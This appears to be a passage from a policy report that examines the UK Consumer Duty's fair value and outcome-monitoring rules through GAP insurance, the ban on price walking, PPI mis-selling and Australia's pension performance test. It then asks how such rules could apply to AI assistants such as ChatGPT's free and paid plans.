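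A charge can be fair on average and still be poor value for one group. The guidance gives the example of fixed fees on small investments. Suppose a firm charges every customer £60 a year and their investments return 5% before fees. Ninety customers hold £20,000 each and gain £940 after the fee. Ten customers hold £1,000 each, earn £50 and end the year £10 worse off. The average customer gains £845, so an assessment based on the average would miss the ten who lose money.

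Firms may charge groups different prices, and may use profits from one product to subsidise another. They must be able to justify the price for each group, but the groups don't have to get equal value.

The test is based on what customers could reasonably expect when they bought the product. Most people with home insurance don't claim in a given year, so in hindsight their premium bought them nothing. The FCA therefore asks whether customers had a reasonable chance of claiming.

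Insurers assess value under separate rules with similar aims, and the FCA treats insurers that follow those rules as meeting the Duty's standard on price and value. Insurance is a useful test of the approach because insurers pay much of the benefit in pounds, so it is easier to measure than most benefits of an AI assistant.

### GAP insurance

When a thief steals a car, the motor insurer usually pays the car's current market value, which may be thousands of pounds less than the owner paid or still owes. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the difference. Car dealers and online brokers sell most of it.

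In September 2023 the FCA wrote to GAP insurers about the value of their policies to customers. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints about the FCA, later reported the letter's figures. The average premium was £330. Only 1.5% of policyholders made a claim in 2022, and the average payment was £608. GAP insurers paid out 6.3% of premiums in claims, while some sellers received more than 70p of every £1 in commission. Motor insurers paid out about 65% of premiums that year.

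Paul Fuller, managing director of the GAP provider AMS Insurance, told Insurance Times that the 6% figure was misleading because GAP policies often last three to five years and claims build up over time. But the FCA's other figures suggest that policies were poor value even over their whole term. If 1.5% of customers claim each year and receive £608, a three-year policy pays out about £27 on average, or 8% of a £330 premium.

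Fuller's argument that providers differed is stronger. AMS said that in 2022 it paid out 23.1% of premiums on add-on GAP policies and 63.5% on stand-alone ones. These are the company's own figures, but they show how a market average could misrepresent a single firm.

The FCA considered the insurers' replies to its letter inadequate. Six firms with about 80% of the market agreed to pause sales by 8 February 2024. Seven smaller firms could continue selling through their existing partners until 14 May. Firms could resume sales once they had shown their products offered fair value. On 24 May the FCA named four firms that had done this, and reported that firms resuming sales were paying "materially lower" commission.

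The FCA has since published the share of premiums that insurers paid out on stand-alone GAP policies, in its *General insurance value measures data 2025*:

| Year | Share of premiums paid out in claims |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 22% |
| 2024 | 104% |
| 2025 | 53% |

GAP insurance claims reached 104% of new premiums in 2024 because insurers sold far fewer policies that year but were still paying claims on policies from earlier years. The figure therefore doesn't show that the product had become good value. The same effect may have raised the 2025 figure, which the FCA cautions may not yet reflect the product's value.

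The FCA's estimate that customers would save around £70 million is also uncertain. The FCA's *Information on GAP Insurance* (2024) explains that officials assumed the share of premiums paid out would rise from 6.26% to around 30%. They applied the difference to the £308.4 million of premiums that customers paid in 2022, which gives £73.2 million, and rounded down. The calculation assumes that people will spend as much on GAP insurance as before, but in March 2025 the motor trade company Intelligent Motoring reported that 90% of dealers no longer offered it. Customers who no longer have GAP insurance save the premium but lose the cover, even if the product was poor.

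The pause also left some people unable to buy GAP insurance. The smaller firms stopped selling on 14 May, before the larger ones were ready to restart. The FCA expected the gap to last three to four weeks and preferred it to extending sales of products that firms hadn't shown to be fair value. It never checked when sales resumed. Buyers often have only 90 days after getting a car to take out a policy, and the Complaints Commissioner found it unclear whether the FCA had fully considered people whose time ran out during the gap. The Commissioner still judged the decision reasonable.

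### Charging loyal customers more

Home and motor insurers used to raise prices each year for customers who renewed, a practice known as price walking. Many firms identified the people least likely to switch and charged them more, while attracting new customers with cheap first-year deals. Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has barred firms from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. It also made automatic renewal easier to cancel.

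Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, examined the results for the FCA. They collected records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering about a tenth of each firm's customers from 2019 to early 2024. That gave them about 7.8 million home policies and 11.7 million motor policies. Average prices changed as follows:

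| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, renewing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Extra paid by renewing home customers | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, renewing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |
| Extra paid by new motor customers | £20.76 | £109.19 |

In home insurance, the gap nearly halved, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Renewing customers' average price fell by only 49p, although inflation would probably have pushed it up without the ban.

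In motor insurance, the gap between what new and renewing customers paid grew, and the researchers counted that as a success too. Renewing drivers are a lower risk on average, so they should pay less than new customers. Before the ban they paid almost as much, so insurers made more profit from them. After the ban, profit margins in both markets rose much less steeply with the number of years a customer had stayed.

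These comparisons don't show what the ban did to prices overall, because the cost of repairs was also rising. Every insurer in the study had to follow the new rule, so there was no group of exempt firms to compare them with. Chan and colleagues used differences in how much the rule affected each firm's products:

1. They grouped policies that had the same insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover.
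2. For each group, they estimated how much the profit margin had risen with each year that a customer stayed before the ban.
3. They compared later price changes in groups where margins had risen steeply with changes in groups where they had not.

Prices in the two kinds of group had followed similar trends before the ban, so the researchers attributed the difference that appeared afterwards to the new rules. They estimated that the rules had reduced motor premiums by £6.63 per policy (range £0.68 to £12.59), or about £185 million a year across 27.9 million policies. They found no statistically significant effect for home insurance.

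The method would miss part of the effect if the ban made insurers compete harder across the whole market, because it would not count the resulting fall in prices at firms that had never practised price walking.

The FCA had forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion for motor customers. The evaluation's central estimate for motor is £1.6 billion, within a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. Firms' average costs also differed from the forecast, and the ongoing ones were higher for firms of every size:

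| | Forecast | Reported by firms |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, one-off cost | £2.2 million | £5.0 million |
| Large firms, one-off cost | £9.4 million | £6.3 million |
| Small firms, yearly cost | £0.3 million | £0.8 million |
| Large firms, yearly cost | £0.7 million | £1.2 million |

Only 11 firms supplied cost figures. Those with high costs may have been keener to report them, so the averages may be too high.

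A lower price isn't better value if the product gets worse, and the evidence on quality was mixed. Average claim payments stayed stable and most limits on home cover rose, but motor customers had to pay more towards each claim. The number of basic "essentials" motor policies on one comparison site almost tripled. Households may have wanted cheaper cover, or insurers may have used the new policies to attract new customers while keeping prices high on older policies.

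The FCA also couldn't identify which customers gained from the change in the price gap, because the evaluation's data described policies and included little about the people who held them. It had introduced the rule three years earlier because one group was getting poor value, but the winners may have been vulnerable people who found it hard to shop around, or wealthy people who didn't bother. Some of the losers may have been people on low incomes who used to switch every year to get the cheapest deal.

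### Free and paid versions of ChatGPT

The Consumer Duty doesn't bind AI providers, but an evaluator can apply its fair value test to an assistant. The evaluator would weigh the benefit, which is the assistant's treatment effect on the user, against any subscription fee, the advertising the user sees, the personal data they give up and the time they spend.

ChatGPT's plans differ in both price and product. The table shows the position in October 2026, based mainly on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*:

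| | Free | Go | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for ordinary chats | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Text chats | Unlimited, with safeguards against abuse | Unlimited | Included |
| Files, images and voice | Separate limits | Separate limits | Higher limits than Free |
| Advertising | Yes, in some countries | Yes, in some countries | None |
| Can the user turn ads off? | Yes, in return for lower limits | Only by changing plan | Not needed |

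The FAQ lists an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for free users, but the release notes describe a move to GPT-6 Luna beginning on 8 October. Luna was the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's Pro plans, which sit above Plus, cost up to $500 a month and include access to the more powerful GPT-6 Astra.

Information is part of what free users give in return for using ChatGPT. OpenAI chooses ads using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, past chats and memories. It says that advertisers never see the conversations, that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health. Users who turn off personalisation still see ads based on the current chat.

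OpenAI's Go plan cost $8 a month when it launched in the US in January 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and subscribers may still see ads. Free users can remove the ads if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. OpenAI could learn something about how much people dislike ads from how many free users choose this, although many may not know the option exists.

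These product pages describe what each plan includes, but an evaluator would still need to measure how much the paid features help users. A stronger model might help little with finding recipes but a lot with challenging a benefits decision. The provider could give a random sample of free users the paid version for six months and compare their outcomes with those of other free users. If the upgrade helped some groups much more than others, the results would show which groups lose most by staying on the free plan.

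A provider can also change the value users get without changing the price. If it moved free users to a weaker model, they would still pay nothing but would get less. Similarly, an insurer can keep a premium steady while making customers pay more towards each claim.

### The same message can use more tokens in some languages

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers build the list of possible tokens by starting with very small units and repeatedly merging the combinations that occur most often in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that rarely appear in the sample remain split into several tokens.

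The writing system can add to the difference. Many of these methods start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the standard encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi character three. The English word "hello" takes 5 bytes, the Russian "привет" 12 and the Hindi "नमस्ते" 18. Merging reduces these numbers, but least for languages with little text in the sample. Developers can narrow the gap with a more varied sample and a longer list of tokens.

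Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, so the same service costs more to run in languages that need more tokens. Members of the public usually pay a flat price or nothing, but speakers of these languages can still get less, because each model can take into account only a certain number of tokens from a conversation. In January 2026, Willison reported limits of 16,000 tokens for free users of ChatGPT and 32,000 for Go and Plus users.

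Suppose the same text takes twice as many tokens in another language as in English. A free user writing in that language would reach the 16,000-token limit after a conversation half as long as an English speaker's. Fitting the English speaker's full conversation would require the $8 plan, which has a 32,000-token limit. Unlimited chats wouldn't help, because the limit applies to each conversation. OpenAI lets users continue in a new chat, sometimes with a summary of the old one, but warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction. Someone working through a long legal letter could get worse help in one language than in another at the same price.

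### A worked example

Suppose trials show that an assistant's free version gives its users benefits worth £24 a month on average, before counting their time. The paid version gives its subscribers benefits worth £40 and costs £20. Free users spend four hours a month with the assistant. Subscribers spend two, because the stronger model needs less correcting. Only free users see ads based on their conversations. For each group:

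net value = benefit − subscription − (hours × value of an hour) − cost of data and attention

The result depends on the values that the evaluator chooses for the last two terms:

| Value of an hour | Monthly cost of data and attention to free users | Net value, free users | Net value, subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | £24 | £20 |
| £2 | £0 | £16 | £16 |
| £5 | £2 | £2 | £10 |
| £5 | £6 | −£2 | £10 |

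If time and data are valued at zero, free users get the better deal. If time is valued at £2 an hour, the two groups do equally well. At £5 an hour, subscribers do better, and if free users also value their data and attention at £6 a month, they would be better off without the assistant.

Valuing each group's time at its own wage can reverse the comparison between groups. Suppose free users earn less, so an evaluator values their time at £2 an hour and subscribers' time at £5, with data and attention at £2. Free users' net value rises from £2 to £14, while subscribers' stays at £10. Free users now appear to gain more than subscribers, but only because the evaluator has treated poorer people's time as less valuable. Using the same value for everyone avoids this, and reporting the hours separately lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice.

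The average can also hide differences among free users. Suppose 80% of them get benefits worth £27, and the other 20%, who write in a language the assistant handles badly, get £12. The average is still £24. If time is worth £3 an hour, and data and attention are worth £2 a month, the average free user gets a net value of £10. The 20% get −£2, even before counting any extra time they spend rephrasing their questions.

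A price can be fair even if some groups get more net value than others. When free users get a net £2 and subscribers a net £10, both groups gain more than they give up. The Duty's test is whether the price is reasonable for each group, and the price here most clearly fails that test for the group that gives up more than it gains.

### Can the test work for assistants?

Many benefits of an assistant have no market price. Nobody can say exactly what a better grasp of algebra or a less lonely evening is worth, whereas an insurer's payments are in pounds. Even in insurance, the share of premiums paid out doesn't count the peace of mind customers get from being covered.

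An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing groups directly. If two groups pay the same, the one that gains less in learning, health and time saved is getting worse value, whatever those benefits are worth. Where each group does better on some measures, the evaluator can calculate how highly users would have to value their time or data for the verdict to change. In the example above, free users do better than subscribers as long as two hours of their time plus their data and attention are worth less than £4. Readers can then judge whether the actual value is more likely to be above or below £4. This method would identify the worst cases, though it won't settle close ones.

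The FCA's guidance requires a fair value assessment of a free product if customers give up data, time or attention to use it. No assessment is necessary when they give up nothing, including money, as with debt advice that someone else funds. The FCA also warns that a product that causes foreseeable harm is unlikely to be fair value at any price. Users can leave a free product, but their choice to stay is weak evidence of value, as is a satisfaction rating. The effort put into an assessment should match what users give up, so a lengthy one makes little sense for a free tool that shows no ads, keeps no data and takes a minute to use.

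The most serious objection is that if a provider had to give free users the same value as subscribers, its cheapest option might be to close the free version. OpenAI makes a related argument in *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, which presents ads as a way to keep the product available at free and affordable prices. Action on fair value can make a product harder to get, as it did with GAP insurance, and the ban on price walking ended many cheap first-year deals.

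The FCA has allowed for this risk elsewhere. Customers often pay for insurance monthly because they can't afford the annual premium, and they are usually charged interest. The FCA's *Falling cost of premium finance saving consumers around £157m a year* reports that the average cost of paying monthly for a typical motor policy fell from £49 in 2022 to £41 in 2026, partly because of regulatory attention and partly because the Bank of England's base rate fell. The FCA decided against capping the price or banning interest, since firms might then stop offering monthly payments to the people who most needed them.

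The Duty permits better and worse versions of a product at different prices, so a provider could keep a basic free assistant and a stronger paid one. The provider would need to show that each group of free users gets more from the assistant than they give up. In the worked example, it could do this by improving the assistant in the language it handles badly, without changing the paid version or closing the free one.

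## How outcome monitoring failed in financial regulation

The Consumer Duty is the UK's second attempt to regulate financial firms by their customers' outcomes. The first was Treating Customers Fairly, a programme run by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA replaced in 2013. Firms had to produce figures showing that they treated customers well, but while they did so, banks and other lenders kept selling insurance that many customers didn't need or couldn't use.

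### Treating Customers Fairly

In the FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2006), the regulator turned firms' existing duty to treat customers fairly into six outcomes for consumers:

1. They can be confident that fair treatment is central to the culture of the firms they deal with.
2. Firms design products for the needs of particular groups and market them accordingly.
3. Consumers get clear information before, during and after a sale.
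4. Any advice they receive suits their circumstances.
5. Products and service match what firms led them to expect.
6. They meet no unreasonable barriers when they want to switch, claim or complain.

The FSA planned no new rules to achieve this and relied instead on management information, the regular figures managers use to run a business. According to the FSA's *TCF Considerations for management information (MI)* (2006), these figures had to measure outcomes and reach people who could act on them, but firms would not generally need to create much new data. This kept costs down but encouraged firms to reuse figures they had collected for other purposes. The FSA later listed overreliance on existing data among the reasons firms fell behind.

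Far more firms started the FSA's programme on treating customers fairly than could test whether it worked. In July 2006, 80% of major retail firms told the FSA that they were at least putting the programme into practice. The regulator gave firms until March 2007 to do so in a substantial part of their business, and Compliance Monitor's *TCF* reports that 93% of major retail groups met that deadline. By March 2008, firms also had to have measures that could test whether they were treating customers fairly. The FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2008) found that only 13% of the 96 firms it assessed had them. The 93% and 13% figures come from different samples, so they are not exactly comparable.

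Many firms had relied on satisfaction surveys. Some combined all the answers into one score, including answers to questions such as whether the branch was clean. Others asked customers whether they were satisfied that the firm had explained all the risks, which a customer can't judge if the firm left one out.

Firms had until a final deadline of December 2008 to demonstrate that they consistently treated customers fairly. In June, the FSA thought that about 80% of its sample could still meet it. In November, the FSA (2008) announced that it would check fair treatment through ordinary supervision and would not publish its promised report on how many firms had succeeded.

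### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses their job. Firms sold it in large volumes between about 1990 and 2009, often alongside a loan. Some customers, such as self-employed people insured against redundancy, could not have claimed on much of their cover. Many also didn't know the full price. With a single-premium policy, the lender added the premium to the loan and charged interest on it, so a £1,000 premium on a five-year loan at 10% would cost about £1,275.

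*Financial services mis-selling* (2016), by the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the scale of the harm. By November 2015, firms had handled more than 16.5 million complaints about PPI and upheld 75% of them. Since April 2011 they had paid £22.2 billion to more than 12 million customers, an average of up to £1,850 each. The NAO estimated that claims management companies, which pursue complaints for a fee, received between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of that. Customers could still complain until August 2019, so the final totals are higher.

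Treating Customers Fairly was designed to detect unsuitable products and unclear information, so it should have detected PPI mis-selling, one of the clearest examples in the market. The programme didn't cause the mis-selling, which began long before it.

### Complaints that arrived years after the sales

Complaints were a poor warning because most came after firms had stopped selling payment protection insurance (PPI). The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, received 1.49 million PPI complaints between 2001 and January 2016. The National Audit Office reports that 93% of them arrived from 2010 onwards. The ombudsman therefore received an average of fewer than 12,000 a year in the previous nine years, while firms were still selling the policies, and about 230,000 a year afterwards.

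A borrower might discover that a payment protection insurance (PPI) policy was useless only when they tried to claim, and most borrowers never had a reason to. Many others learned only from publicity and claims companies that they had been mis-sold insurance. Someone monitoring complaints in 2006 would have seen a modest problem. In 2014, customers made 2.3 million PPI complaints to firms, and the same person might have concluded that sales practices were getting worse, although large-scale selling had ended about five years earlier.

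The FCA could not correct for this delay, because its data on complaints to firms didn't show when the alleged mis-selling took place. With that date, it could have calculated complaints per 1,000 policies sold in each year, although the rates for recent years would still have been too low until customers had time to complain. The National Audit Office nevertheless considered complaints the best overall measure available.

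In 2008 the FSA listed some indicators that could reveal problems earlier and that firms were already using for PPI, including the share of claims they rejected and why, and how many customers cancelled the insurance but kept the loan. If a firm sells redundancy cover to self-employed people, rejected claims can reveal the mistake as soon as some of them lose work. These figures would still miss customers who never claimed, so a firm would also need to check a sample of sales against what each customer needed.

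### Warnings that did not stop the selling

Mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI) continued after people had identified it, which late complaints can't explain. In September 2005, Citizens Advice made a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a whole market, citing PPI's high prices, limited cover and poor claims handling. The Independent reports that the Office of Fair Trading then took 16 months to refer the matter to the Competition Commission.

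The FSA also knew about the problem. Its June 2008 update on Treating Customers Fairly warned that many firms were not making the price of PPI clear, and that many policies did not appear to match buyers' needs. It also described a firm whose senior managers received too little information to identify problems with PPI sales. Measurement had failed in that firm, but the regulator had enough evidence to describe the harm across the whole market in some detail.

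The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards blamed both the banks and their regulators for the delay. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that banks had ignored warnings about PPI for a significant period and used legal challenges to hold up action against them. Executives had followed their own reading of the detailed rules instead of asking whether they were treating customers fairly. The Commission also found that regulators had responded slowly and inadequately to mis-selling.

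Some of the ignorance inside banks may have been deliberate. The Commission argued that senior bankers knew they would not be punished for what they couldn't see, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Their sales staff earned high rewards for selling and risked dismissal if they didn't. A manager in that position has little reason to commission figures that might show the sales were unsuitable.

The FSA's director of conduct risk defended the regulator's record by telling The Independent that it had carried out 24 investigations and three wider reviews, visited more than 200 firms and imposed significant fines. Those figures measure the regulator's effort but don't show whether fewer people bought unsuitable policies. The FSA had criticised firms for measuring effort instead of outcomes. MoneySavingExpert's *MPs call for stronger financial regulation* (2012) reports that Parliament's Treasury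 Committee considered the FSA "dominated by a box-ticking culture".

Both parliamentary committees judged with hindsight, and nobody can know how much worse the selling would have been without Treating Customers Fairly. But evidence was still lacking after the FSA was abolished. When the National Audit Office asked 20 firms about their practices, 14 of the 15 that replied said their most senior board kept a dashboard of conduct risks. The auditors still found no clear reduction in mis-selling in the information available to them, though the law prevented them from seeing much of what the FCA held on individual firms. The Public Accounts Committee's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling* (2016) urged the FCA and the Treasury to "do more to know how much mis-selling is happening now".

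### The same faults under the Consumer Duty

The FCA has examined firms' monitoring under the Consumer Duty in three reviews. In June 2024 the FCA reported on 20 larger insurance firms, mostly using board and committee papers from late 2023, only months after the Duty began. The FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024), published that December, covered the first annual reports of 180 firms, 55 of them smaller ones. The July 2026 review drew on board reports, requests for information and a survey of 56 firms. Several of the faults closely resemble those the FSA had found in 2008:

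| Fault | Treating Customers Fairly, 2008 | Consumer Duty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting activity as an outcome | Firms counted the product reviews they had carried out | Insurers counted the value assessments that were overdue |
| Reporting figures without explaining them | Operational detail swamped senior managers | Board papers contained many figures but no account of what they meant |
| Relying on good intentions | Firms that claimed to put customers first assumed they were treating them fairly | Firms asserted that their products met customers' needs, without figures to test it |

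Reports to insurers' boards often included little more than the number and timeliness of value assessments, and sometimes left out basic figures such as the share of premiums paid out in claims. Having no overdue assessments shows only that staff finished the work on time. The insurer might still have found that every product it assessed was poor value.

Even the FCA's examples of good practice can blur the distinction between sales and good outcomes. In its review of board reports, the FCA praised a small firm that noticed customers abandoning applications on pages about fees. The firm simplified the pages, more customers completed their applications, and the FCA took this as a sign that they understood the costs better. That may be true, but more completed applications also mean more sales, and a customer who understands a high fee for the first time might sensibly leave. The firm could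 have checked understanding by asking a sample of applicants what fees they would be charged. In July 2026, the FCA criticised firms for using conversion rates, the share of potential customers who go on to buy, as a stand-in for outcomes.

Thresholds were another weakness. In the 2026 review, one firm had set limits for complaints, customer retention and the pass rate in its file checks, but could not consistently explain what it had based them on. If a firm investigates only when complaints exceed five per 1,000 customers, complaints could quadruple from one per 1,000 to four without triggering an investigation. A firm that never breaches its limits may be serving customers well, or its limits may be too loose. A better-run firm in the same review reconsidered its targets at least once a year, partly to make sure they were not too easy to meet.

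Before the FCA criticised the pooling of vulnerable customers in 2026, some firms had already treated vulnerability as a "catch all" category in the board reports. A pooled total could hide the problems of terminally ill customers trying to claim early on life insurance. The FCA warned insurers that these customers could get poor outcomes if nobody monitored their experience of claiming.

Firms also continued to rely on indicators that arrive late, as complaints had with PPI. The 2026 review describes how one firm selling high-risk products used an alternative. The firm compared each customer's net deposits with their declared income and reviewed customers who exceeded a set threshold. It closed the accounts of those who were borrowing to trade and checked on the welfare of some who made frequent deposits. It could act before a customer had lost everything or thought of complaining.

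The reviews show that these faults recur, but not how common they are. The FCA mostly refers to "some" or "many" firms without giving numbers, and the three samples differ in size, sector and date, so the reviews don't show whether monitoring has improved or deteriorated since 2024.

### When the figures were there and firms did not act

One firm in the FCA's review of board reports described its support for vulnerable customers in detail, although its own data indicated that fewer than half of them were getting good outcomes. Another drew favourable conclusions even though the ombudsman continued to uphold a high share of complaints against it. Existing measures were enough to show that something was wrong at both firms, but someone needed to read the figures, challenge the firm's description and decide what to change.

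The Consumer Duty requires a firm's board to approve the annual report on outcomes and agree any action. In 2026 the FCA found that many boards concentrated on reviewing and approving reports and did not push for further action. Better data would not fix this, and might make the problem harder to notice, because a thick report can look like evidence of careful oversight.

Other firms acted but didn't find out whether their actions worked. One found that its LiveChat conversations were confusing, that verifying customers was subject to delays, and that customers had to contact it repeatedly about the same problem. It agreed to train staff, improve how they escalated difficult cases and explain to customers what to expect. Later evidence showed that staff still passed customers from one person to another and didn't always resolve complex problems the first time. A firm that recorded only whether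 staff had completed the training would have marked the problem as solved.

A second firm in the review gathered better evidence after adding a chat service to its app. Over six months, the average time to a first reply fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. Resolution time is the more useful measure because a fast first reply may only be an automated greeting. But the new service may have attracted easier questions, which would shorten the average without helping anyone with a difficult one. The firm could have addressed this by comparing similar questions before and after the change, or by checking how often customers came back with the same problem.

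### Monitoring that led to a change

The clearest success in the 2026 review came from a firm selling high-risk products that studied the applicants it had rejected, data that many firms would ignore. It wanted to see whether its sales channels were reaching suitable customers. Some channels sent large numbers of applicants with too little income or savings, so the firm ended its relationships with two affiliates, outside businesses it paid to bring in customers.

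The measure worked well because it was available before the harm occurred, pointed to a cause, and concerned something the firm could change. An average across accepted customers would have missed the problem, since the unsuitable applicants never became customers. However, the evidence doesn't include outcomes for the rejected applicants. Nobody reports what happened to them, and the affiliates could have sent similar people to a less careful firm.

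A small lender in the review of board reports changed its pricing after examining repayments on one of its loans. It found that the flat fee was not fair value for some customers who repaid early. It began charging in proportion to how long they had the loan, so those customers paid less.

Some insurers in the FCA's June 2024 review compared outcomes for customers by age, residency status or time with the firm. They found differences and either investigated further or took action. These insurers were a minority of a small sample, and firms that expect to find differences may be more willing to look for them. Still, the findings suggest that outcomes differ between groups of customers in ordinary insurance products, and that firms can detect this with data they already hold.

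### A clear test with side effects: Australian pension funds

A regulator could avoid vague monitoring by setting one precise measure and a penalty for failing it. But firms may then pursue the measure at the expense of what it was meant to represent, which makes the measure less reliable. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Australia has applied such a test to pension funds since 2021. Employers there must pay into a pension fund for most workers, and those who don't choose a fund generally go into a default product. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the funds, tests these products every year. The score is:

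(actual return − benchmark return) + (median administration fee − the product's administration fee)

The actual return is the annual average after investment costs and tax, measured over several years (seven in the first test, later up to ten). The benchmark return is what the product would have earned, after typical costs and tax, if it had invested its planned mix of assets in standard market indexes. Fees are measured as a percentage of a typical member's savings. A product fails if its score is below −0.5 percentage points a year.

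Suppose that an index of shares returns 8% a year and an index of bonds returns 3%, both after costs and tax:

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned mix | 60% shares, 40% bonds | 30% shares, 70% bonds |
| Benchmark return | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Actual return | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Administration fee | 0.1 points above the median | Equal to the median |
| Score | −0.7 points | 0 |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

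Fund A fails the test, although its members earned 0.8 percentage points a year more than fund B's after fees. The test compares each fund with its own planned mix of investments, so it can detect a fund that carries out its plan badly but not one whose plan is too cautious for a 25-year-old. It was designed this way because a simple ranking by returns would reward funds for taking more risk during a rising market.

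A fund that fails the test must write to its members to tell them that the product has performed poorly and suggest that they consider moving. If it fails two years in a row, it can't accept new members until it passes.

The penalty gives managers a strong reason to stay close to the indexes, even when that may be worse for members, because the test doesn't reward a fund for beating its benchmark. Suppose a fund expects to beat its benchmark by 0.3 points a year by choosing its own investments, with a standard deviation of 2 points a year. If its fees are at the median and each year is independent, it has about a 10% chance of failing a ten-year test through bad luck. It could reduce that chance to almost nothing by copying the indexes cheaply, but its members would lose the extra 0.3 points. If the benchmark returned 6% a year, that would leave their savings about 8% smaller after 30 years.

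Funds and investment managers told an Australian Treasury review, which began in 2022, that the test had led them to keep portfolios closer to the benchmark and to be wary of investments that the indexes represented poorly. This is evidence that behaviour changed, but it comes from firms that would benefit from a looser test. It also doesn't establish that members lost money, because many managers who depart from an index fail to beat it.

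Defenders of the test reply that it got people out of poor funds. In 2021, 13 of 76 default products failed, with about a million members between them. Most of the 13 later closed or merged with other funds, which moved many members who had never acted on the warning letter. Some of these mergers might have happened anyway, since APRA was already pressing weak funds to improve or leave the market. By 2024, no default product failed. That could reflect better funds, lower fees, the departure of the worst products or closer copying of the indexes, so the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the test helped.

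Whether the test helps members overall depends on how much some gain by leaving bad funds and how much others lose because their funds become too cautious. If one member in ten moves from a fund that trails its benchmark by 1 percentage point a year to one that matches it, the average gain across all members is 0.1 points a year. Excessive caution would cancel that gain if it lowered the other nine members' returns by about 0.11 points a year each. Judging the test therefore requires estimating what cautious funds would otherwise have earned, as well as counting the people who left bad ones.

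Under the UK's Consumer Duty, a firm can choose a measure so loose that it never has to act. An Australian fund can't choose its own measure, but it can improve its chance of passing the performance test in ways that don't help its members. A regulator could reduce this problem by also checking results that carry no penalty, such as members' total returns at each age.

### Whether the Consumer Duty has helped customers

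Nobody yet knows whether the Consumer Duty has improved customers' outcomes overall. The three FCA reviews examined how firms monitor and report, not how a representative group of customers fared. The FCA acknowledges that inadequate monitoring does not necessarily mean poor outcomes. A small firm may keep weak records but know its customers well and treat them well. A large firm's impressive dashboard does not guarantee that it does the same.

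Individual successes also don't show whether the Consumer Duty has improved outcomes overall. Commissions on GAP insurance fell sharply after the FCA acted, but regulators choose the worst cases for that kind of intervention, so these cases are a poor guide to the average product. Changes in customers' finances since 2023 are also hard to attribute to the Duty, because inflation and interest rates have changed too.

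The Duty took effect in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for closed products, which existing customers still hold but firms no longer sell. Researchers could compare how outcomes changed in the two groups during that year, but the result would be uncertain because closed products tend to be older and firms may have improved both kinds at once. Researchers could also compare products that the Duty affected strongly with products it affected little, as the evaluation of the ban on higher renewal prices did for that ban. Both approaches need records of customers' outcomes from before July 2023, and firms that began measuring outcomes only because of the Duty won't have them.

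## Whether financial conduct rules would work for AI assistants

One reason to give AI providers a duty like the Consumer Duty is that their users, like a bank's customers, usually know less than the company and have little bargaining power, for example when they ask about a rash or a pension. Which? (2026), a UK consumer organisation, also argued in a submission to the FCA that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be obsolete, whereas a rule about outcomes applies however the technology works. But Which? also notes firms' complaints that such general rules left them unsure what the FCA wanted.

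Even if users need similar protection, the same rules may not work. The Consumer Duty depends on three conditions:

1. The firm can find out what happens to its customers.
2. Each product has a purpose and intended customers, so the firm knows what a good outcome would be.
3. Someone outside the firm can demand its figures, make it change and order compensation.

### What a provider can see

A bank's records show when a customer misses a payment or incurs a late fee, but an AI assistant's provider may see a user ask about his debts and never learn what he did next. A provider required by law to report outcomes might just report what it can count, such as flagged conversations and ratings. Financial firms did much the same when they reported their own activity as outcomes.

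Banks, like AI providers, can't see everything that happens to their customers. A lender may not know that a customer skipped meals to make a payment, and it has to ask customers whether they understood a letter. An AI provider can also ask its users, though it has a reason to prefer questions that will get flattering answers.

An independent body could survey users instead. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, recommends that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consider monitoring how far consumers rely on AI and whether it harms them. The FCA could start by adding questions to its *Financial Lives* survey. If the survey again reached 17,950 people and 10% of them had used an assistant for a financial decision, it would include about 1,800 such users. If 20% of those users had lost money as a result, the FCA could estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage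 points. For a group that made up 5% of those users, or 90 people, the margin of error would be about 8 points.

A permanent panel of users could recruit extra people from small groups and follow them for several years. Members could choose to share their chat histories, and the panel could include non-users for comparison. If the provider didn't know who was on the panel, it couldn't give members better service than other users. The panel would still be too small to measure most rare harms.

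Providers will see more of what happens to users as assistants begin to act for them. For example, an AI agent that moves someone's savings has a record of the interest rate before and after. However, Mills expects good outcomes to become harder to demonstrate as agents take over these tasks, because an agent may make thousands of small decisions and the customer may not notice a loss until later. The provider would have better financial records but less evidence that the customer understood and agreed to what the agent did.

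### Whether an assistant has a purpose

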